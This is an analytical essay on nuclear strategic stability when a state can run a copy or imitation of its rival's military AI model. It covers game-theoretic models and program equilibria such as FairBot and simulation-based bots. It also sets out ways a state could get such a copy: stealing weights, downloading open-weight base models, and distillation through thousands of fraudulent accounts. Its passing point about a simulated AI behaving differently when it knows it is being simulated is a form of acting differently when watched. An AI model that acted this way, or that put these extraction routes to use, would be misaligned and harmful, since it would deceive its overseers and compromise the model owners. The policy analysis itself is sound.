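# Strategic stability when one side can simulate the other's decision system

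## What does it mean to simulate a rival's decision system?

In nuclear strategy, strategic stability is a balance between rival states in which neither has reason to start a war that both would rather avoid. Strategists developed the theory for leaders who had to guess at one another's intentions. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and draft plans. Unlike a general, an AI model is a file that whoever holds it can run as often as they like. A state that held its rival's model, or a close imitation of it, could give it crises that have not happened yet and record its responses.

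In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are in dispute over a strait, and one is planning a blockade. It has obtained the AI model that the other side's naval staff uses to turn intelligence reports into a ranked list of options. Over several months, its analysts run the blockade through the model five thousand times, varying the number of ships, the wording of the public warning and the losses on each side. As long as nobody fires on a warship, the model ranks an armed escort for the tankers first in nineteen runs out of twenty. Once a warship is sunk, it ranks a missile strike on the blockading fleet's home port first. When the real blockade begins, the admirals running it already know what advice the other side's staff is likely to receive.

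That knowledge could calm the crisis. The blockading state has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first to protect itself. But it also knows roughly how far it can push. It can stop every tanker and board a few, as long as it leaves the warships alone. If copies are useful in this way, states will also want to steal their rivals' models and hide their own. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the blockaded state knows about the copy, how accurate the copy is, and how far the two sides' interests conflict.

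### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making the harm they expect from the response outweigh what they would gain. Some governments use the word more broadly. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes a Russian military encyclopaedia that defines "strategic deterrence" as a coordinated system of measures, with and without the use of force, to keep another side from inflicting damage on a strategic scale. Zatsepina worries that AI systems built on different doctrines will misread each other's signals. An analyst with a copy of a rival's system faces the same risk. A limited strike meant as a warning under one doctrine may look like the start of a war to an analyst trained in another.

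Zatsepina, following the nuclear analyst James Acton, divides strategic stability into crisis stability, where neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis, and arms-race stability, where neither has an incentive to race for more of them. A copy of a rival's model affects both, because it changes what a state expects in a crisis and what it wants to acquire beforehand. By the standard Horowitz (2026) gives in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, two sides that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt when the balance is stable, so war can still happen, but only if one of them chooses it.

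That definition depends largely on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could answer it. A copy of a rival's decision system doesn't disable those weapons, so a state that knows exactly how its rival would retaliate still suffers the retaliation. The copy might reveal the rival's threshold for retaliating, which is valuable mainly to a state that means to operate just below it.

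### What there is to simulate

Militaries now use AI mostly for advice. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Conventional use is already widespread. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges data streams and intelligence for commanders, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A senior official said at the conference Harper covered that the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran.

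A newer American project, Agent Network, uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The strategy behind the project describes a wider role for agents. In it, the Department of War (2026) asked for them to support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

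Humans formally keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. American early-warning systems are semi-automated, but human operators still interpret the sensor data (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, a policy that Horowitz cites as evidence of military caution. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to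 Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments easily disavow launch by algorithm but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

It is less clear how far AI has entered nuclear systems below the level of the launch decision. Scharre and Depp mention little beyond work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes the integration as already underway. The two accounts are compatible if "integration" includes supporting software, which it probably does.

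A state would usually want to simulate its rival's whole *decision system*, which is everything that turns a crisis into a military choice: the AI model, its instructions and data, the sensors that feed it, and the people who approve its output. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, describes a nuclear decision as the end of a long process of this kind. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and Shanahan thinks no current modelling or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. If the owner cannot simulate such a system, neither can a rival that has stolen one component of it.

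Simulating just one component of a rival's decision system may still be useful. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) says the most consequential nuclear risks may come from AI that has no launch authority but shapes what commanders believe. A rival who can run the advisory model learns what those commanders are likely to read and which option they are likely to see first.

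A *copy* is the rival's actual model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A state could get one by theft. A *surrogate* is a different model, built or chosen to behave like the rival's. A state could make one by training it on the rival model's outputs. The *simulator* is the state that runs a copy or surrogate, and the *simulated side* is its rival. *Fidelity* is how often the copy or surrogate does what the rival's fielded system would do in the same situation.

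A simulation can reproduce a rival's model accurately but predict the decisions of the whole system much less accurately. Suppose a copy reproduces the model's top recommendation every time, but the rival's officers follow that recommendation in only eight cases out of ten. The copy then predicts what the state will do correctly 80 percent of the time, and mistakes about what the rival's sensors will have reported could lower that figure further.

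The Pentagon is interested in the general idea. Its AI website, AI.mil, lists a project called Ender's Foundry that aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation so that American forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". The listing does not show that anyone runs a rival's own model.

### Three small games

Game theory offers a compact way to study the value of having a copy of a rival's decision system. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The tables below list the simulator's payoff first.

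The stand-down game is about trust between two states whose forces face each other across a border. The simulator can rely on the other side and pull its troops back, or hedge and keep them in place. The simulated side can reciprocate a withdrawal or exploit it.

| Simulator's choice | Simulated side reciprocates | Simulated side exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| Hedge | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

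The numbers come from an investment example in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023). A saver with $100,000 is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage it. Honest management earns $50,000, which the saver and the company split, but a dishonest company takes the full $150,000.

If the simulator relies, the simulated side does best by exploiting, which brings it 150 instead of 25. The simulator can foresee this, so it hedges and gets 0 instead of -100. Both sides end up with nothing, although both would prefer the top left corner. In other equilibria the simulated side intends to reciprocate some of the time, but the simulator still hedges and both sides still get nothing. The simulated side exploits with a probability of at least one in five in each of these equilibria, and even at one in five, relying brings the simulator an expected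 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, which is no better than hedging.

A *commitment* would solve the two states' problem. This is a choice that one side fixes in advance and the other side can see and must then respond to. If the simulated side could commit to "reciprocate" and show that it had, the simulator would rely, and each would get 25.

Chicken is a contest of nerve. Each side can yield or stand firm.

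| Simulator's choice | Simulated side yields | Simulated side stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Stand firm | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here each side's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. That gives two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other yields, and each side prefers the one in which it stands firm. In a third equilibrium, both sides use *mixed strategies*, which means they choose at random with fixed odds. Suppose the other side stands firm with probability q. Yielding then brings 3 − q on average, and standing firm brings 4 − 3q. The two are equal when q is one half. So each side stands firm half the time, each averages 2.5, and they collide one time in four.

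Commitment works differently in this game. A side that visibly commits to standing firm gets 4, because the other side then gets 2 by yielding and only 1 by standing firm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and one way to picture this is a machine that visibly removes the option of backing down. The Soviet Union built something like this, called Perimeter. By most accounts, as Horowitz relates, the system would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if it found none, pass launch authority to local commanders. Accounts still differ on how Perimeter functioned and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it, which makes it a rather poor commitment in the game theorist's sense, since a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

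The guessing game offers no opportunity for cooperation. A defender guards one of two sites, and an attacker, who can simulate the defender, picks one to hit.

| Simulator's choice | Simulated side guards north | Simulated side guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |
| Attack south | 1, -1 | -1, 1 |

Whatever one side wins, the other loses. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds, and each has an average payoff of zero.

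These payoffs are illustrative and can't be used to forecast war. The two lopsided equilibria in Chicken depend only on the order of the payoffs, but the odds in the mixed equilibrium also depend on their size. If a collision is worth -97 instead of 1, which is closer to how people feel about nuclear war, each side stands firm only one time in a hundred, and the chance of a collision drops from one in four to one in ten thousand. The games do show how far the two sides' interests conflict. In the stand-down game they share a goal but lack trust, in Chicken they share only the wish to avoid a collision, and in the guessing game they share nothing.

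### Who can see what, and who knows it

Simulation may be mutual or one-sided. If both sides can read each other's programs, each can base its choice on what the other's program contains, as studied in the theory of program equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues study the one-sided case. In their model, the simulator gives up some of its payoff to learn what the other player will do, then plays its best response. They also assume that the simulated AI either cannot tell that it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge. Otherwise, it could behave well in the simulation and differently outside it, and the simulator would learn little.

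It matters just as much whether the simulated side knows, when it designs its system, that a rival can run it. Under *known simulation*, the design itself becomes a commitment, because the rival will see it and have to respond to it. In a game of Chicken, a state might then build a system that never yields. Under *secret simulation*, the state designs its system for an opponent who has to guess what it will do, although the opponent can actually run it. The state will therefore build different systems in the two cases, even if the rival's copy is exact in both.

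Simulations also differ in what the simulator learns. *Exact-choice simulation* reveals the action the system will take, while *probability simulation* reveals only the odds of each action. In the guessing game, an attacker with exact knowledge wins 1 every time. An attacker who knows only that the defender tosses a fair coin gains no advantage. If the defender instead guards the north seven times in ten, an attacker who knows this goes south and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

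The analysts simulated a blockade of the strait without the blockaded state's knowledge. Five thousand runs gave them odds of nineteen in twenty, but they still could not be sure what the state would do in a real crisis, because its staff may query its model only once and its officers are free to ignore the answer.

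## How could a state obtain a copy of a rival's military AI?

The analysts in the blockade example already had the rival staff's model. In practice, getting it would be the hard part. A state could steal the weights. If its rival built on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, the state could download that model. If the rival built on a commercial model, the state could buy an account or get one by deception, ask the model questions and train an imitation on the answers. If none of these methods worked, it could model the rival's leaders and doctrine from public and secret records.

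What a state obtains by each method depends on how militaries build their systems. Most of the systems described below began as a *base model*, a general-purpose model trained by a company. A military may then train the model further on military material (fine-tuning). It also writes instructions for the model and connects it to databases and sensors. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general-purpose models make it cheap to adapt civilian AI for military use, and that other states then struggle to tell civilian and military AI apart. A state that wants to simulate a rival's military model may therefore be able to buy a closely related one.

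### Stealing the weights

The surest way to get a true copy is to steal the model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that a thief then needs little else besides computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model without limits, and the owner never sees the questions.

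RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The defender's main advantage is the size of the file, because frontier models (the most capable of their time) take up terabytes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes over three years. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a physical limit on outgoing data that would hold even if every other defence failed.

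The "SL5" in that title comes from RAND's scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers running untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
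| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

In 2024 RAND judged security level 5 (SL5) "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders guess. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, placed most of them between SL2 and SL3. If those guesses are right, the companies could keep out a criminal gang but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service.

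A thief who steals from the company gets only the base model, because the military's fine-tuned version is kept elsewhere. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has agreements to run frontier models directly on classified networks with no outside connection. A spy would have to get into one of those networks to steal the fine-tuned weights. That is presumably harder, but RAND's examples of severe breaches include some at several American intelligence agencies, so it is possible. The spy would also need to know which model to take. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

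Even the fielded weights don't include the instructions that tell the model what job it is doing, the intelligence reports it reads before answering, or the live feed from sensors. The instructions may be the easiest of these to steal, because they may be only a page long. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework from weights to know-how, including the software and prompting techniques around a model. They note that small, simple secrets are harder to protect because one person can memorise them.

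Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also argue that know-how can be worth more than any single set of weights, because a rival can use it to build successive generations of models. For a state that wants to simulate the other side's model, the weights are worth more, because they would reproduce that model's choices. A stolen training recipe would help the state build a capable model of its own, but not necessarily one that makes the same choices.

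A stolen copy also goes out of date. Frontier models change every few months, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt new ones within 30 days of release. They add that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months. A state that stole a model's weights months ago therefore couldn't be sure whether its rival had moved to a newer model or was still waiting for one to be certified.

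### What the known breaches show

In the best-documented recent breach, a handful of people in a private online chat group gained the use of Mythos, an AI model, in April 2026. The American company Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's habits from an earlier leak. It got in on the day the model was publicly announced and still had access about two weeks later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Neither account mentions stolen weights.

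A state trying to simulate a rival's decisions could use this kind of access to give the model hypothetical crises and see how it responds. But the model would still run on its owner's computers, so the owner could record the questions, change the model or cut off access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He inferred this from how easy the break-in looked and offered no direct evidence.

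RAND also knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and a second that arguably counts. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists another security lapse in the industry, a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. That information would be more useful to a competitor than to a state trying to simulate a rival's system.

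None of these accounts describes the theft of a military decision model, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that had stolen such a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### Downloading the open model underneath

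If a rival builds its military AI on an open-weight model, a state can download the base model without espionage. Pomfret and Pang (2024), for example, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's leading research body, the Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B. Meta had released that model for download, though it said the Chinese military was not authorised to use it. The model's 13 billion weights take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a phone.

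An American analyst could have downloaded the same file in an afternoon, but would lack the fine-tuning, for which the researchers used 100,000 military conversation records, according to The Decoder. ChatBIT was also a research project, and a published paper does not show that any command used it.

There is broader evidence on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a report for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, finds in military procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is adopting the company's models. A dozen PLA tenders from 2025 mention DeepSeek models and only one mentions Alibaba's rival Qwen models, according to the foundation's count, cited by the trade publication DroneXL (2025). Reuters said it could not verify all the tenders (Taipei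 Times, 2025). In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that could "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" (quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*).

It is much less certain how far DeepSeek is used in actual decisions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) describes a manual from a defence mobilisation office in Nanjing on using it for evacuation planning and other non-combat work. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA is likely using it for intelligence as well, relying on a Chinese contractor's claim to have supplied such a system. According to the Jamestown Foundation report, PLA experts want to use it throughout command, communications and surveillance, but some powerful Chinese institutions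 remain sceptical. The public record therefore shows purchases and plans, but no case of a Chinese naval staff asking DeepSeek what to do about a blockade.

A downloaded model also lacks anything the army adds later. Recorded Future describes a patent application from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals and other intelligence. If the PLA built such a model on public weights, an outsider who downloaded those weights would lack everything the model learned from the secret training.

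Scientific American distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which should also come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify the system. A familiar complaint is that open-weight models lack this material, but a state simulating a rival's AI can do without most of it. The state needs the weights to run the model, but not the training history.

Publishing the weights also changes what the simulated side knows. A military that builds on DeepSeek has to assume that every rival has the same base model, so it must design its system almost as if it knew it was being simulated. It can still hope that nobody has guessed its instructions or its fine-tuning data. The United States armed forces, by contrast, rely heavily on commercial models with secret weights, so a rival would have to work from the answers those models give.

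### Questioning and imitating a commercial model

The US military's dependence on commercial AI models is public knowledge. During the war against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that Pentagon policy also provides for department-wide access to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. However, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* notes that OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or sensors in the field. The Iran example also involves choosing targets in a war already under way, which is quite different from advising on whether to start one.

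The simplest way is for the rival to open an account and describe a crisis to the public version. The answers come from the real base model, but this works only as long as the company keeps selling that version and doesn't notice who is asking. *Distillation* removes those conditions. The rival sends the commercial model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones, without ever seeing the original weights. It can then run this surrogate on its own machines after the account is gone.

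In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had carried out distillation attacks on Claude, generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

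Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these laboratories and argues in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for American export controls on chips, which it supports. But only Anthropic can see its own traffic, and it says that in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their platforms. The scale it reports seems credible enough. All three campaigns went after coding, tool use and the ability to carry out long tasks, which a company would want for building a better product. They don't show an attempt to predict the American military.

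A state that wanted a model to imitate the advice a rival's AI gives in a crisis would ask about blockades, ultimatums and sunken ships, and it might not need to ask many questions. The five thousand runs in the blockade example amount to about a thirtieth of DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three. Anthropic looks for enormous volume, repetitive structure and many accounts working on the same narrow skill. Five thousand war-gaming questions from a few dozen accounts would be repetitive, but they would be far harder to spot in ordinary traffic than any of the three campaigns.

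Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, says adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because anyone with a subscription can use the commercial models underneath them. Chinese laboratories have less computing power than American ones, and distilling these models lets them skip much of the expensive training. He cites a public leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. He thinks distillation accounts for a significant part of that change, though he concedes that its share would be complicated to measure.

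Elbaum worries that the United States will lose its lead. That is a separate problem from becoming predictable, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a Chinese laboratory distils an American model and improves on it, so that the student plans naval operations better than the teacher does. By Elbaum's measure, that would be very bad for the Pentagon, but the student would be a poor surrogate because it would recommend things that the American model would not. Now suppose the student can barely write code but repeats the teacher's habits, including its mistakes, across a few hundred kinds of maritime crisis. It would do nothing to close the capability gap, but it would be exactly what the blockading state's analysts would want for predicting the American model's recommendations.

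Elbaum's remedies would also affect predictability, although he doesn't propose them for that reason. He wants the Pentagon to negotiate a period of exclusive access to important new models before their public release, during which a rival would have no public version to query. He also wants the military to keep tuning its models on fresh data from the theatre of operations, which would make the fielded model increasingly different from the one on sale. The two may currently differ little. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts with vendors don't secure the rights, and that it has no unified way to give frontier models the operational data they need.

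A commercial chatbot would be a poor stand-in for a rival's military AI if the rival's armed forces moved from general-purpose models to ones built for military use. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes several young companies, run or financed by veterans, that want to sell the Pentagon models with some basic understanding of war.

### Modelling the leaders and their doctrine

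A copied model, whether stolen, downloaded or distilled, does not include the officers who approve its output. Intelligence services have long tried to account for the human part of a rival's decisions by writing profiles of foreign leaders, and a language model could do a version of the same work. Analysts would give it a leader's speeches, the state's published doctrine, records of past crises and whatever their spies had collected, then ask it to respond to a new crisis in that leader's place. The result would stand in for the people in the decision system, but it would contain nothing of the rival's AI and would miss whatever the leaders had kept to themselves.

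The evidence that states do this is thin. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, says that generative models can fill war games with plausible adversaries, which is the simplest form of the technique. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 (CSET, *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*). Some are for systems that would use open-source data to support strategic decisions. Such a system might include a model of a foreign leader, or it might only summarise foreign newspapers.

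Doctrine is easier to obtain than private intentions, and some of it is public. The American manual on targeting, which Kane and Chaudhry summarise, requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before the commander approves a strike. An analyst could write those steps into a surrogate almost word for word, but officers may not follow them under pressure. Kane and Chaudhry cite a *+972 Magazine* investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision, though the Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation's account. If review elsewhere is similarly quick, the machine's output would be a better guide to the final decision than the manual.

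## What happens when both sides can read each other's programs?

A state that steals or imitates its rival's model doesn't reveal its own system, and the rival may not even know about the theft. The best theoretical argument that transparency would keep the peace concerns the opposite situation, in which each side reads the other's program before either acts. Theorists have known since the 1980s that this can make cooperation stable between players who would otherwise betray each other. Whether their result applies to stolen models depends on how reading each other's programs makes cooperation stable.

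### Choosing a program instead of an action

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of two rivals can either cooperate by keeping its missiles off alert or defect by putting them on alert. The payoffs below are from Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

| First side's choice | Second side cooperates | Second side defects |
|---|---|---|
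| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side that goes on alert gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side stays off alert, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side also goes on alert. So both go on alert and get 1 each, although both would prefer to stay off alert and get 3. The stand-down game has a milder form of this problem because only one side gains by cheating.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let players choose programs instead of actions. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then picks an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this *program game*, meaning that neither player can gain by switching programs alone. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

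If the programs cooperate or defect regardless of what they read, being able to read them makes no difference. Tennenholtz's solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both sides submit it, the texts match and each side gets 3. If one side switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other side's program defects and the side that switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither side therefore has a reason to switch.

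In the ordinary game, a side that secretly goes on alert gets a payoff of 4 because the other side's choice doesn't change. In the program game, it has to change its program to go on alert, and that change makes the other side defect, so it can no longer get 4. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither side has a reason to change its program when both programs always defect.

The same trick solves the stand-down game. Both sides submit the same program, which has a part for each side. If the programs match, the first side withdraws its troops, the second reciprocates, and each gets 25. If they don't match, the first side keeps its troops in place, so a second side that rewrites its program to exploit the withdrawal gets 0.

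Conditional promises of this kind are older than computers. The paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, which each party promises to honour if the other does. Courts can enforce a contract between companies, but two nuclear powers have no court to enforce theirs. A program that carries out its own penalty would therefore be very valuable to them, if both trusted the computer running it.

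If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the two files have to be identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Even an extra space in one file would have the same effect. Two rival navies would have to agree on a single file, down to the punctuation, and put it in charge of both fleets, and if they could negotiate that, they could probably have settled the original dispute.

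### Looking for a proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, based on the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is what the paper calls *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

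The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so its choice depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on without end. Mutual defection looks at least as likely as mutual cooperation.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Suppose the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof. Each FairBot would find in it a proof that the other cooperates, and would then cooperate, making the statement true. Anyone can therefore show from the code that the statement is true if it is provable, without knowing whether a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in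 different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot therefore doesn't cooperate with a side that would never retaliate, which is roughly what a deterrence theorist would expect.

A real program can't search through proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* showed that the argument still works when proofs are limited in length, if the limit is large enough. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) apply this result to two programs that limit proof length. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. CUPOD instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect.

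Two CUPODs both defect, even though CUPOD sounds like the more peaceful program. Löb's theorem works just as well with cooperation and defection swapped, so each CUPOD proves that the other will defect, and defects in response. In military terms, two systems that hold their fire unless they can prove the other side will attack end up at war, while two that attack unless they can prove the other side will hold back stay at peace. Critch and colleagues argue that game theory is poorly prepared for such programs when even the outcome of a single game is this hard to foresee. They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since given a computer-checked proof that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so the trusting side is exploited.

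All of these programs are a few lines long. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. The models that armed forces now use are large neural networks. The interviewer in *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast episode with Oesterheld, suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded confidence, but it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still holds when confidence replaces proof.

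Ordinary code is much easier to judge by reading than a neural network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that make random choices. If a state published its rules for using force as code, its rival could learn a good deal by reading them. A rival given a model's weights could run the model but would learn very little from reading the weights themselves.

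### Running the other program

A program can run its opponent's program without having to prove anything about it. The obvious design does this and copies the output. If both sides submit that design, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever produces an answer.

Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium*. With some small probability, say one in a hundred, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation will most likely start another, until one simulated program hits the one-in-a-hundred case and cooperates. Each program above it then copies that result, so the top-level program cooperates too. This takes about 99 nested simulations on average, far fewer than the five thousand runs in the blockade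 example.

A side that switches to a program that always defects averages 1.03 instead of 3. It gets 4 in the one case out of a hundred where the other program cooperates without simulating it first, and 1 otherwise. A higher chance of such cooperation would end the simulations sooner but also raise the average payoff from defecting. That average reaches 3 when the chance is two in three, and exceeds 3 when the chance is higher.

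Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit for tat needs earlier rounds to work from, but the program gets a similar effect from simulations within a single encounter. That would suit nuclear rivals, who cannot count on a second round.

This design also works on programs that nobody can interpret, including neural networks. The two sides don't have to choose the same design. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that his program cooperates with DUPOC and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a little blind cooperation, so one state's engineers could rely on proofs and the other's on simulation. The only exception is the identical-program design, because it defects against all the others.

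With a third nuclear power, each program has to simulate two opponents, each simulation starts two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep they all simulate. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's design can.

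### Peace is one equilibrium among many

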